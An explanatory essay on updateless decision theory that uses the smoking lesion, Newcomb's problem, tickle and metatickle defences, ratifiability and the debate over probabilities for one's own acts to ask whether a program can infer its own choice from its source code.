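# Inferring one's own action from one's own algorithm in updateless decision theory

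## The smoking lesion and the idea of consulting one's own code

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice for agents that are computer programs or can usefully be thought of that way. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed it in August 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of the later work on it also appeared. An agent that follows UDT picks the output of its own algorithm that is best across all the worlds it cares about, including those its observations rule out. Such an agent may also be able to read its own program, which gives it a kind of evidence about its behaviour that people do not have. It could use this evidence for self-inference, which means deriving its own action, or the probability of that action, from facts about its own algorithm.

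The idea came out of an older debate over evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT), particularly one example that philosophers use against EDT.

### The smoking lesion

Egan (2005) gives a standard version in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*. Susan is debating whether to smoke. She knows that smoking correlates strongly with lung cancer, but only because a lesion tends to cause both. Among people with the lesion, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, and the same is true among people without it. Susan would rather smoke than not, whether or not she is going to get cancer. Egan thinks it is clear that she should smoke.

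This is a common-cause problem, in which a hidden factor influences both an act and a bad outcome, but the act does not cause the outcome. The lesion screens off smoking from cancer, so someone who already knows whether Susan has the lesion learns nothing more about her cancer risk from seeing her smoke.

The story has a drawback, since smoking really does cause lung cancer. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) therefore replaces the lesion with a parasite that attracts its hosts to cats and also has unpleasant side effects. The agent receives a kitten and has to decide whether to pet it. The structure is the same, so readers who find the smoking version distracting can substitute the kitten version throughout.

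Some numbers make the disagreement exact. The lesion has probability 0.5. People want to smoke with probability 0.8 if they have the lesion and 0.2 if they do not, and ordinary people smoke exactly when they want to. Cancer has probability 0.9 with the lesion and 0.1 without it. Smoking is worth 10 units of utility and cancer costs 100. In a population of a thousand people, the expected counts look like this:

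| | Smokers | Smokers with cancer | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 people with the lesion | 400 | 360 | 100 | 90 |
| 500 people without it | 100 | 10 | 400 | 40 |
| Everyone | 500 | 370 | 500 | 130 |

In the whole population, 74% of smokers get cancer, compared with 26% of non-smokers. Within each of the first two rows, smokers and non-smokers get cancer at the same rate, 90% with the lesion and 10% without it.

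### What EDT and CDT do with the correlation

Both theories rank acts by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the possible outcomes. The difficulty is where the probabilities come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it. His mistake is to treat passing as unrelated to studying. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the traditional remedy, which is to divide the possibilities into states that are independent of the acts. But "independent" can mean either that the act gives no evidence about the states or that it has no effect on them. The two readings agree in the student's case but not in Susan's, because her smoking is evidence about the lesion but has no effect on it.

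Write *a* for an act, *s* for a hidden state of the world (here, lesion or no lesion), and U(a, s) for the expected utility of doing *a* when the state is *s*. Then:

EDT: choose the act that maximises Σₛ P(s | a) · U(a, s)

CDT: choose the act that maximises Σₛ P(s) · U(a, s)

The two lines differ only in the weight on each state. An EDT agent uses the probability of the state conditional on the act, and a CDT agent uses the unconditional probability. CDT is somewhat more general than the second line, since acts often affect the things that matter; those effects enter through U(a, s). Everitt and colleagues derive both lines from a causal graph with an arrow from the hidden state to the act and arrows from both to the outcome. Deleting the arrow into the act gives the CDT line, because it treats the act as set by an outside intervention.

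In Susan's case, the expected utility of smoking is 10 − 90 = −80 with the lesion and 10 − 10 = 0 without it. Refraining yields −90 and −10. Of the 500 smokers in the table 400 have the lesion, so P(lesion | smoke) = 0.8, and by the same count P(lesion | refrain) = 0.2. EDT then gives

smoking: 0.8 × (−80) + 0.2 × 0 = −64

refraining: 0.2 × (−90) + 0.8 × (−10) = −26

and the EDT agent refrains. CDT uses 0.5 for the lesion in both rows:

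smoking: 0.5 × (−80) + 0.5 × 0 = −40

refraining: 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−10) = −50

and the CDT agent smokes. The margin of 10 is simply the pleasure of smoking. In the EDT calculation the same pleasure is up against a 48-point difference in expected cancer costs, so it would have to be worth more than 48 before an EDT agent lit up.

The case for CDT, as Everitt and colleagues put it, is that an act under my direct control should not change my beliefs about things that it does not affect. A defender of EDT can answer that if people with the lesion are more likely to perform the act, then the act is information about the lesion, whatever causes what, and that it is odd for a rational agent to ignore information. Egan describes EDT as the rule of doing whatever one would be happiest to learn that one had done. Critics dislike this rule because Susan's refraining would be good news without making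 anything better.

The figure of −26 shows what has gone wrong. It is the average result for people who refrain in the ordinary course of life, and they refrain because they have no wish to smoke, which most often means they have no lesion. Suppose instead that a law forced all thousand people to refrain. Five hundred of them would still have the lesion, five hundred would get cancer, and the average would be −50. A law that forced everyone to smoke would bring it to −40. An EDT agent who refrains because of the calculation above has borrowed the statistics of people who refrained for a different reason. (The best-known reply on EDT's behalf, the tickle defence, starts from roughly this point: Susan can notice her own craving, and the craving has already told her whatever her act could.)

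### Newcomb's problem

CDT handles the smoking lesion well, but Newcomb's problem is the standard reason for hesitating to adopt it. The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the problem in print in 1969. Before the agent chooses, a very reliable predictor sets out two boxes. The transparent box holds a thousand dollars. The opaque box holds a million dollars if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. An EDT agent takes only the opaque box, because this is strong evidence that the million is there. A CDT agent takes both, because this brings a thousand dollars more whatever the opaque box contains, but it usually finds the opaque box empty.

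With these sums, one-boxing has the higher conditional expectation if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Because such low accuracy is enough, Everitt and colleagues argue that problems with the same structure are fairly common: employers guess whether employees are trustworthy, spouses guess whether their partners are faithful, and someone who wants to predict a program may be able to read its code. Philosophers disagree about the answer. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of the 931 responses favoured two-boxing and 21.3% favoured one-boxing.

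The smoking lesion and Newcomb's problem look alike formally. In each, something hidden is correlated with the act but not caused by it, and much of the agent's utility depends on it. EDT uses the correlation in both problems, and CDT ignores it in both. Anyone who wants Susan to smoke and also wants the million dollars, as Dai and most others who work on UDT do, needs a principle for distinguishing the two correlations. One candidate is that the predictor has, in effect, worked through the agent's own reasoning, whereas the lesion has not. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a post that appeared within a week of Dai's proposal, uses this idea to build a theory closely related to UDT, in which an agent chooses as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it carries out. The predictor's guess depends on that output, but Susan's lesion does not.

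Egan has another objection to CDT. In his example, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Paul would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would much rather live in a world with psychopaths than die. If Paul follows CDT and starts out thinking he is probably not a psychopath, pressing looks good to him, because pressing does not turn anyone into a psychopath. Egan finds pressing irrational. He blames the fact that CDT holds the agent's prior beliefs fixed while it compares the acts, which is the same feature that gave the right answer for Susan. So an agent should sometimes learn something about itself from its own choice, and a solution to the smoking lesion that forbids all such learning goes too far.

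### Agents that are programs

Decision theorists often describe an agent as standing outside its environment and acting on it, which is accurate enough for a chess program. Everitt and colleagues contrast this with an agent that is part of its environment and computed by it. Such an agent selects its actions, and those actions are also consequences of how the world is. In their example, looking at cat pictures can be both a way to procrastinate and evidence of bad air in the room.

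Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, specifies the agent's situation precisely by asking the reader to take the position of an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to a string of bits, X, that contains all its memories and sensory data. It decides by returning an output string, Y. Dai rejects the suggestion that the agent should just run S and see what it outputs, because that wouldn't help someone who is still asking what S should be.

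What S returns on X is a logical fact, which mathematics alone settles and which could not have been otherwise. It is still possible not to know it. Suppose someone writes down a random 400-digit number and a short program that tests whether a number is prime. The number and the program determine the answer, but until the program has run, the person should put the chance of a prime at about 1 in 900, which is how often primes occur among numbers of that size. This is logical uncertainty, uncertainty about logical facts that one has not had the means to compute. Standard probability theory cannot represent it, because it assigns probability 1 to every mathematical truth from the outset. Dai called the matter an open problem and used a placeholder for the solution, a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that somehow gives the agent beliefs about the consequences of its possible outputs.

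An agent can be in this position with respect to itself. It may know S and X completely and still be uncertain what S returns on X, because the computation, which is the agent's own deliberation, has not finished. There is a fact about what the agent will choose, just as there is a fact about the 400-digit number, and the agent learns that fact by choosing.

### Conditioning on the code first

Dai later recalled that, while reading about the smoking lesion, he thought an EDT agent would get the problem right if it knew its own source code and conditioned on that before deciding what to do. In the notation above, the agent would replace P(s | a) with P(s | a, my code is S). The hope is that the act gives no evidence about the lesion beyond what the code already gives. If so, the probability of cancer is the same number *c* for both acts, smoking has expected utility 10 − 100*c* and refraining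 has −100*c*, so the agent smokes whatever *c* is. It would do so without appealing to causation, by using more of its evidence than Susan did.

Dai concluded that the idea "doesn't quite work", but it later helped him formulate UDT, and he has called the smoking lesion a central motivation for the theory. Dai (2012), in *List of Problems That Motivated UDT*, also names Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma, logical uncertainty and the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about what to believe when one cannot tell which of several awakenings this is. Elsewhere he says that puzzles like Sleeping Beauty, about an observer's own place in the world, first led him to think in an updateless direction. The natural way to reconcile these recollections seems to be that the lesion contributed the part about code and the puzzles like Sleeping Beauty contributed the part about not updating, although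 Dai does not divide the credit in quite that way.

He also did not explain in that remark why the idea falls short. There are at least two possible reasons, and they are easy to confuse.

One question is whether the inference from code to action is valid, and whether an agent can draw it while it is still deliberating. Anyone outside the agent can learn the action by running S on X. But if the agent itself proves that it will smoke, refraining has probability zero, and P(s | refrain) is undefined because its denominator is the probability of refraining. The agent can then no longer compare its two options by EDT's formula. Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem in their own framework by requiring the agent's model to give every action a positive probability in every hidden state. They also assume that the agent follows a deterministic policy, so they accept that the model will not match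 reality on this point.

The other question is whether the inference, if the agent can make it, leads to good choices. An agent can predict its own action correctly and still choose badly. For example, a program whose only instruction is to refrain could contain a valid proof that it will refrain, but it would score −50 in the smoking lesion, where −40 was available. Whether a correct self-prediction favours one act over another depends on what the agent does with the prediction.

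The second worry is pressing in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor bases its guess only on the agent's source code. An agent that conditions on its code and then reasons as it did about the lesion will conclude that the code already settles what is in the opaque box, and that its choice is no further evidence about the contents. It will therefore take both boxes for the extra thousand dollars, and the predictor, having read the same code, will have left the opaque box empty.

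## How knowing one's desires or code makes the choice uninformative about the lesion

Conditioning on one's code is similar to the tickle defence of EDT, which relies on Susan noticing her own craving to smoke. The defence assumes that the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to. Her craving is the "tickle", which *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) defines as a reliable signal of the hidden state.

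### The argument from desire

Write L for the lesion, D for the desire to smoke and A for whichever act Susan performs. By assumption the lesion influences the act only through the desire. So among people with the same desire, those who have the lesion smoke exactly as often as those who lack it, which means that P(A | D, L) = P(A | D). Bayes' theorem then gives

P(L | A, D) = P(L | D) · P(A | D, L) / P(A | D) = P(L | D)

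The desire screens off the act from the lesion. Susan knows D, so she should be using P(L | D) before she considers either act, and supposing that she smokes or that she refrains does not move it. In the running example P(L | D) is 0.8, so her risk of cancer is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 whatever she does. EDT now gives

smoking: 10 − 74 = −64

refraining: −74

and Susan smokes. The value of smoking is the same −64 that the uninformed EDT agent calculated. Only the value of refraining has moved, from −26 to −74, because the −26 belonged to people who have no wish to smoke and Susan now knows that she is not one of them. A CDT agent who has noticed the same desire arrives at the same two figures, since 0.8 is now its unconditional probability for the lesion.

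The tickle defence works even if the agent's desire leaves her unsure whether she has the lesion, as long as her act gives her no further evidence about it. Susan's probability of 0.8 leaves her in real doubt, and her act does nothing to reduce that doubt. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, assumes more than the defence needs when he describes the agent as learning that he has the gene by noticing his desire.

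Yudkowsky's own example makes the reversal sharper because the act in it is beneficial. A gene called CGTA makes people chew gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses, while the gum itself protects against abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die; among people without it, 8% and 11% do. Suppose that, as with the lesion, 80% of chewers and 20% of non-chewers have the gene. Then about 73% of chewers and 29% of non-chewers die, so chewing gum appears to raise the risk of death. Someone who knows that he craves gum gives the gene a probability of 0.8 whether or not he chews. His chance of dying is then about 73% if he chews and 81% if he doesn't.

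In Susan's case, nobody in the table of a thousand people wants to smoke but refrains. In the evidential theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, as *Metatickles and Ratificationism* explains, a conditional probability is a quotient of two unconditional ones, so the probability of cancer given that someone wants to smoke but refrains would be 0/0. The table therefore cannot supply the figure of −74, which comes from the assumption that the lesion works only through the desire. Suppose that one in a hundred of the people who want to smoke refrains for a reason unrelated to the lesion, such as a promise to a spouse. Four of these five people have the lesion, and 74% of people who want to smoke but refrain for such reasons will get cancer.

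### The same step with source code

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, applied this reasoning to programs in an informal tutorial that a listener recorded and posted to LessWrong. He replaced cigarettes with candy, which one type of agent likes more than the other. Agents of the type that likes it more always die early. Someone who learns that she has eaten candy can infer which type she probably is, though eating it does her no harm. Christiano's remedy is to look directly at the algorithm the agent is running, after which eating the candy adds no information about her type. Dai's recollection that the smoking lesion led him towards UDT comes from a comment on this tutorial, which he thought explained well why UDT solves the problem when EDT does not.

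In the running example, suppose the lesion changes the agent's program S by raising the value of smoking in its utility function from 0 to 10. The agent reads S and finds the 10. If the lesion is present in 80% of cases with such a program, the agent sets the probability of the lesion at 0.8. Its output depends only on S and its input X, so once it has taken both into account, the output gives no further evidence about the lesion, and the expected utilities are −64 and −74 as before.

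This argument is more secure when the agent knows its code than when it knows only its desires. Susan has to assume that the lesion affects her behaviour only through her desire to smoke. She could be wrong, because the lesion might also weaken her will or make her reach for the packet without thinking. A program's output is a function of S and X, so barring a hardware fault, the lesion can affect the output only through S or X, and the agent has both. The agent still has to identify the lesion's effect in them. If it cannot inspect its own utility function, it may have the complete text of S and still learn about its lesion from what it does.

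The code version is also odder because S and X already fix the output. Christiano relies on the agent's logical uncertainty about the output. The agent can know what utility would go with each output before it knows which one it will return. It then picks the output with the highest expected utility conditional on the mathematical fact that S returns it. He regarded this as essentially EDT, except that a statement about a particular algorithm replaces the vague "you" in "the action that you took".

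A fact of that kind is a theorem about S, and it would be true whether or not this agent had a lesion. An agent that has already drawn its conclusions about the lesion from the contents of S should therefore not revise them when it learns what S returns.

In 2012 a LessWrong commenter gave a compact version of the same proposal, in which the code could be genetic as well as computer code. UDT is called updateless because Dai's agents do not update on their observations, but the commenter thought the name meant that UDT does not revise its beliefs about its code based on its decision. The commenter was still right that the agent knows its code before it decides and learns its output only by deciding.

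### How much the act may still reveal

Self-knowledge is rarely complete, so some evidence about the lesion may leak through the act after all. Let *q* be the agent's probability for the lesion, given everything it knows and the supposition that it performs a particular act. The risk of cancer is then 0.1 + 0.8*q*, which costs 10 + 80*q* units of utility. If *q* is higher for smoking than for refraining by an amount *g*, then

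value of smoking − value of refraining = 10 − 80*g*

An EDT agent will still refrain if *g* is greater than 0.125. In the original calculation *g* was 0.6, and for an agent who fully knows its desire it is 0. The threshold shrinks with the benefit of smoking. If smoking were worth only 1 unit, the agent would refrain whenever *g* exceeded 0.0125, so agents with little to gain need very good self-knowledge to get the right answer.

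This gives some force to an objection by the philosopher David Lewis, whose *Causal Decision Theory* (1981) accused the evidential theory of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". He argued that the tickle defence shows at most that a fully self-aware agent will never face a problem like Susan's. People who are partly ignorant of their own motives also have to decide what to do, and a theory of rational choice should not lead them to the wrong choice.

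Suppose Susan senses a craving, and her introspection about her desires is right 99% of the time. If she also thinks that she will smoke exactly when she wants to, like the people in the table, her near-certainty does not help. Refraining would prove that she had misread herself, so her probability for the lesion would fall to 0.2 and the gap would return to 0.6. She does better if she thinks her act is only loosely tied to her desire. Suppose she expects to act against her desire one time in five, whatever it is. If her introspection is right 95% of the time, *g* is about 0.097 and she should smoke, by a margin of a little over 2 units. If it is right 90% of the time, *g* is about 0.168 and she should refrain.

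A defender of EDT could reply that a rational person ought to treat uncertain evidence this way. Lewis's point still holds, because the partly ignorant Susan has the same body and options as the fully informed one and smoking harms neither, yet only the informed Susan gets to enjoy it.

### Metatickles and ratifiable acts

The philosopher Ellery Eells gave a more ambitious defence in his 1982 book *Rational Decision and Causality*. The simple version needs a craving that the agent can feel. Eells assumed instead, in a passage that Huttegger quotes, that a common cause leads a rational person to an act by giving her beliefs and desires in light of which the act is best. He also assumed that the agent believes this about herself. A rational agent then needs to know only her own probabilities and utilities, not feel any special sensation, because any hidden cause must have worked through them.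 Huttegger calls a proposition about the agent's beliefs and desires a "metatickle". Once she knows the relevant metatickle, the act is no further evidence about the cause.

This argument then depends on the agent knowing her beliefs and desires. According to Yudkowsky, Eells answered that an agent who introspects badly can treat her tentative decision as evidence and then reconsider.

Jeffrey's ratifiability relies on a similar idea. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, dates it to 1983 and treats it, like Eells's tickles, as an attempt to reconcile EDT with CDT. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best when one supposes that one has made a final decision to perform it. The test assumes that someone can decide on one act and perform another, such as deciding not to smoke and then smoking. It also assumes that the decision already provides whatever evidence the performance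 would give.

Suppose Susan knows nothing of her desire, and that deciding to refrain is as good a sign that she lacks the lesion as refraining is in the table. Given that she has decided to refrain, her probability for the lesion is 0.2 and her risk of cancer is 0.26, whatever she goes on to do. Refraining is then worth −26 and smoking −16, so refraining fails the test. Given that she has decided to smoke, the probability is 0.8, smoking is worth −64 and refraining −74, so smoking passes. Eells's process of reconsideration gives the same result. Susan first leans towards refraining, then takes account of that leaning and switches to smoking, and on the third pass finds no reason to switch back.

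The order of events matters, though, because the process can get stuck if Susan learns about herself only gradually. The philosopher Brian Skyrms showed this for Newcomb's problem with a simple model of deliberation, in which the probability of an act rises while that act looks better and falls while it looks worse. He took the metatickle idea to mean that the evidential gap between the acts closes smoothly as the agent becomes certain what she will do.

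The same model applies to the lesion. Let *p* be Susan's probability that she will smoke, and let the gap be 2.4*p*(1 − *p*), a formula chosen only because it equals the original 0.6 at *p* = 0.5 and is zero at *p* = 0 and *p* = 1. When *p* is between about 0.055 and 0.945, the gap exceeds 0.125 and refraining looks better. If Susan starts undecided, *p* therefore falls. Once it drops below 0.055, smoking looks better and *p* rises again, so she settles at about a 5.5% chance of smoking. She will reach a firm decision to smoke only if she started more than 94.5% sure that she would.

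Khan cites Lewis and Skyrms as arguing that such attempts fail. Huttegger thinks Skyrms's argument is the deeper problem, because it works even if we grant Eells and Jeffrey's assumptions about self-knowledge. He responds by dropping one assumption that Skyrms shares with Eells and Jeffrey. He finds plausible models of deliberation in which EDT and CDT come to agree, and he claims that they conflict only when the agent expects not to be fully effective as an agent. The trap in Susan's case depends on her learning about her motives only by making up her mind. If she knows her desire from the start, the gap is zero throughout and *p* can rise to 1.

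Yudkowsky instead objects that the metatickle procedure is complicated. The agent has to assign probabilities to its own decisions, sometimes revising them sharply, and nothing guarantees that the process will end. Three passes were enough for Susan, but Skyrms's model shows that this depends on how the agent learns about itself. He also objects that Eells took the defence to recommend both boxes in Newcomb's problem, a conclusion that most decision theorists of the time counted in its favour. Yudkowsky wants a theory that recommends chewing the gum and taking one box, with a formal account of why the defence applies in the first case but not the second, so that the defence isn't used only where one likes the result.

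In *Evidence, Decision, and Causality* (2014), his book-length case for EDT, the philosopher Arif Ahmed defends the tickle argument without Eells's repeated reconsideration. His two premises are that the lesion causes smoking only through the agent's present desires and beliefs, and that the agent knows enough about these for the act to provide no further evidence about them. He defends both as claims about realistic cases, pointing out that addictive drugs act on desire through the brain's reward pathway. He also calculates how confident the agent must be for the argument to work, so it doesn't require perfect self-knowledge. This seems the right way to defend the tickle argument, though Lewis's partly ignorant agent remains a real exception whenever the agent's confidence is below that threshold.

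### Which smokers count as evidence

Another objection to the uninformed calculation, which doesn't depend on tickles, is that its statistics describe people who mostly did what they felt like, whereas Susan is calculating expected utility. People who throw away expensive things tend to be rich, but someone who throws out a good coat shouldn't expect to find more money in the bank. Similarly, hearing that someone chews gum gives a friend reason to worry that he has the gene, but much less reason if she also hears that he never cared for gum and took it up last week after reading a study about abscesses.

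Contributors to LessWrong extended the problem to a town of a thousand EDT agents who cannot perceive their desires and who know the statistics in the table from elsewhere. They all refrain. Half of them still have the lesion, so refraining is no evidence about it in this town, and there are no smokers to compare with. The advice to refrain therefore relies on a correlation that would disappear if everyone followed the advice. If the townspeople decide that only agents like themselves are relevant, and that smoking would be no evidence about the lesion either, they get CDT's figures of −40 and −50, and they all smoke.

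This is a good reason to distrust the figure of −26, but a weaker guide to what should replace it. In a town where everybody refrains, a resident could still suspect that the first person to smoke has the lesion. EDT agents also don't always remove the correlation. In a town where everyone can perceive their desires, those who want to smoke do so and the others refrain, which reproduces the table exactly. So the problem as Egan states it is compatible with a population of EDT agents, provided they know what they want.

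Choosing the right comparison group is a familiar problem in medicine. In LessWrong discussions, a specialist in causal inference gave the example of HAART, a combination drug treatment for HIV. Patients on HAART die more often than patients not on it, because doctors give it to the sickest. An EDT agent that relied on the raw death rates would withhold a treatment that saves lives.

Statisticians can correct for this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 patients have bad vital signs and 90 of them get the drug, while another 100 have good vital signs and 10 of them get it. Among patients with bad signs, 50% die with the drug and 80% without it. Among those with good signs, 5% die with it and 10% without. Overall, 45.5% of treated patients die and 17% of untreated ones. To find the drug's effect, statisticians average the death rates over all 200 patients, which gives 27.5%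 if everyone got the drug and 45% if nobody did. The original example has two rounds of treatment, the first at random and the second at the doctor's discretion. The averaging is more complicated there because the first round affects the vital signs on which the doctor bases the second.

The calculation doesn't include the patients' underlying health, which affects both their vital signs and their chances of survival. Nobody needs to observe it, because the doctors based their decisions on vital signs and earlier treatment, which are on record. A statistician can often get the right answer this way without anyone having seen the hidden factor. This is a serious challenge to the tickle defence as a general method, because under that defence the agent is supposed to look for the hidden factor or for a desire that stands in for it.

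Defenders of EDT replied that the theory takes conditional probabilities as inputs and does not require anyone to get them by counting records. A doctor who decides by EDT knows how the earlier doctors chose their patients and that her own prescription comes from a different process. Her probability that this patient will die if she prescribes the drug should reflect this knowledge and match the statistician's figure. The critic answered that she can get that figure only by using causal assumptions, and that anyone who does a causal analysis and writes the result as a conditional probability is using CDT under another name.

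The critic is right about the assumptions, since correlations alone do not settle what causes what, but the last step goes too far. An agent can use causal knowledge to work out its probabilities and still choose by EDT's formula. Newcomb's problem shows that agreeing on the causal facts does not determine which formula to use, because people who agree on every causal fact about the boxes still disagree about how many to take. The tickle defence uses causal knowledge to work out probabilities in this way. Susan has grounds for her figure of −74 for refraining only because she believes that the lesion acts only through her desire.

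## What happens if the agent can work out its choice in advance

Reading its own code helps a program with the smoking lesion problem only while the program does not know what it will do. An ideal Bayesian reasoner that knows the program S and the input X is already certain of its act, because the output of S on X is a mathematical truth.

This breaks EDT's formula. If S returns "smoke", refraining has probability zero, so its conditional expectation, E[U | refrain], is undefined. The agent can work out that smoking has an expected utility of −64, but it has no value for refraining to compare it with.

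A few people who had promised their spouses not to smoke were enough to fill a similar gap in the table of a thousand people. No such exceptions can fill the gap here, because "S returns 'refrain' on X" is false in the same way as "7 × 8 = 54", and there is no population in which it is occasionally true. This is probably at least part of why Dai's idea "doesn't quite work".

### A circle in the definition of EDT

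In a 2013 LessWrong discussion, one participant described EDT as a procedure in which the agent considers each act in turn, supposes that it sees itself perform the act, updates on this by Bayes' rule, and records the expected utility. The agent then chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Another participant replied that the update depends on what EDT does. An agent that knows it follows EDT cannot update properly on "I refrain" without taking into account whether EDT refrains in this situation, which is what the procedure is supposed to determine.

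The first participant answered that the agent supposes only that it sees itself act, and nothing about what EDT recommends. But if the agent knows it follows EDT, seeing itself take an action implies that EDT recommends that action.

In another example from the same discussion, everyone who has a certain lesion jumps into an active volcano, and nobody else does. An EDT agent that values its life will not jump, even if it has the lesion, so the perfect correlation fails for such agents. Nobody can therefore fix all the probabilities used in the calculation before knowing its result.

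One possible repair is to look for a fixed point, meaning an answer that EDT would still give if the agent were certain of giving it. There may be more than one. Suppose the agent that knows its code stipulates a value *q* for the otherwise undefined probability of the lesion given the act it is certain not to perform. If it is certain that it will smoke, smoking is worth −64 and refraining is worth −(10 + 80*q*). With *q* at 0.8, the value the code supports, refraining is worth −74, so smoking is a fixed point. If the agent is instead certain that it will refrain, refraining is worth −74 and smoking is worth 10 − (10 + 80*q*), or −80*q*. If it thinks that only the lesion could make it smoke, *q* is 1 and smoking is worth −80, so refraining is also a fixed point. The agent cannot choose between the two answers by consistency alone, and it loses 10 units if it chooses the wrong one.

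A less demanding version lets the agent revise its act probabilities until they stop changing, as in Skyrms's model of deliberation. Hájek explains in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius counts the resulting probabilities as the decision, even if they are nowhere near 0 or 1. In the earlier example, Susan's probability of smoking settled at 5.5%, which is odd for someone who could simply smoke. This approach also requires an agent that starts out unsure of its act, so the ideal reasoner can't use it.

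Another repair is to replace conditioning on the act with a different way of supposing it. CDT deletes the arrow that leads into the act, and Yudkowsky's theory does something similar with a different graph. An agent can use either method even if it knows what it will do, but an agent that does so is no longer following EDT. Yudkowsky's approach also needs an account of logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if a program returned a different output from the one it actually returns.

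A less drastic proposal is to keep conditional probabilities but not define them as quotients. Hájek has long argued that they are basic, so P(lesion | refrain) can have a value even though P(refrain) is zero. This works for an act the agent is sure it won't perform, as long as the act is logically possible, but not for one that contradicts a mathematical truth. Under Karl Popper's axioms for basic conditional probabilities, everything has probability 1 given a contradiction, so Susan's getting cancer and her not getting it would both have probability 1 given that she refrains.

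Finally, the agent could stay ignorant of its own algorithm, S. It can then condition on either act, but the act becomes evidence about S, and through S about the lesion. Reading the code was supposed to solve that problem. Christiano's version uses a better kind of ignorance, logical uncertainty, in which the agent knows S but has not yet computed what it returns. But the agent then needs probabilities for mathematical statements it hasn't settled, and it has to decide before it works out what S returns.

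### Probabilities for one's own acts

Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether people can have probabilities for acts they are still deciding on. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that they cannot, and Isaac Levi later summed up this view as "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), separates two versions. On the weak thesis, a deliberating agent never gives one of her options a probability of 0 or 1. On the strong thesis, she gives them no probabilities at all. EDT's formula works only for agents who fit the weak thesis. The strong thesis would remove the formula's denominator, which is the probability of the option, and would also rule out an agent that is uncertain about its own output.

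These theses appeal partly because deciding is different from forecasting. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) gives the example of a volunteer who lets neuroscientists implant a chip that controls her behaviour. When they tell her they are going to send her for a walk at lunchtime, she predicts that she will go, but she hasn't decided to. This difference doesn't rule out having a forecast while deciding.

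Spohn's main argument was that probabilities for acts play no role in choosing between them. A decision maker chooses the act she likes most, given its likely results, however probable it was that she would choose it. This is nearly right about EDT, where P(a) matters only as a divisor. If the informed Susan halves her probability of smoking and keeps her conditional probabilities the same, she still gets −64 and −74. Rabinowicz suggests that an EDT agent could have the conditional probabilities without the unconditional ones.

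However, as Hájek points out, CDT sometimes requires unconditional probabilities of actions. One example is Egan's case of a button that kills all psychopaths. Suppose Paul thinks he is 95% likely to be a psychopath if he presses the button and 5% likely if he doesn't. His overall probability of being a psychopath is then 0.14 if his probability of pressing is 0.1, and 0.86 if it is 0.9. CDT uses this overall probability to weigh the danger of pressing, so Paul cannot apply CDT without some probability that he will press.

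Probabilities for acts are also hard to get rid of, because other probabilities imply them. In one of Hájek's examples, a man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Any probability he assigns to her worrying is therefore also his probability of going to Iraq. Similarly, the uninformed Susan's risk of cancer is 0.74 if she smokes and 0.26 if she refrains, so an overall risk estimate of 0.5 commits her to a 0.5 chance of smoking. Under the strong thesis, she could not make such an estimate until she had decided whether to smoke.

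A ban on act probabilities also favours CDT from the start. Spohn, in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, explains that if an agent's model contains no probabilities for her acts, her acts cannot have causes in it. An arrow from the lesion to smoking would represent the probabilities of smoking with and without the lesion, and the ban excludes both. Without the arrow, smoking is no evidence about the lesion, so the uninformed Susan gets CDT's figures of −40 and −50. The ban is therefore a poor premise for anyone who hopes to get the right answer from EDT by adding facts about the agent's code, because it produces that answer before the agent has looked at any code.

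### The betting argument

Spohn and Levi also argue from the idea that people's probabilities show in the bets they will accept. Rabinowicz defines an agent's betting rate as the price at which she would be equally ready to buy or sell a bet, divided by the amount the bet pays. If that price is 90 for a bet that pays 200, her betting rate is 0.45, and on this view so is her probability that the bet will pay out.

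Suppose someone offers the informed Susan bets on whether she will refrain. Smoking is worth −64 to her and refraining −74. She should accept a bet that costs 89 and pays 100, because she can then refrain for a total of −74 + 11 = −63, which is better than smoking. She should turn down a bet that costs 1 and pays 10, because refraining would then give her only −65. No single betting rate describes her choices, since she will pay 89% of the prize for the first bet but not 10% for the second. As Spohn said, only the net gain matters to her.

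Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, applies the argument to the act the agent prefers. Susan, who prefers to smoke, would pay any price up to 100 for a bet that pays 100 if she smokes, since she can buy the bet and then smoke. Her betting rate for smoking is therefore 1. If betting rates are probabilities, she is certain she will smoke, and she can no longer treat refraining as a possibility.

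Rabinowicz objected that someone who is unsure whether she will perform an act may be wary of betting on it. Levi replied that this changes the case, because in his example "buy the bet and smoke" is an option that Susan knows she can carry out. He is right about the example, but the bet is then a poor measure of how likely she thought she was to smoke. Owning the bet gives her an extra reason to smoke, so her willingness to buy it shows what she would do if she owned it, which may not be what she expected to do before the offer. Hájek compares this with falling asleep. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so.

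Levi grants that his conclusion depends on equating betting rates with probabilities. He allows that an agent could have probabilities for its options while deliberating, but calls them "a useless epiphenomenon" for the purposes of deliberation. His claim is therefore much weaker than his slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction" suggests.

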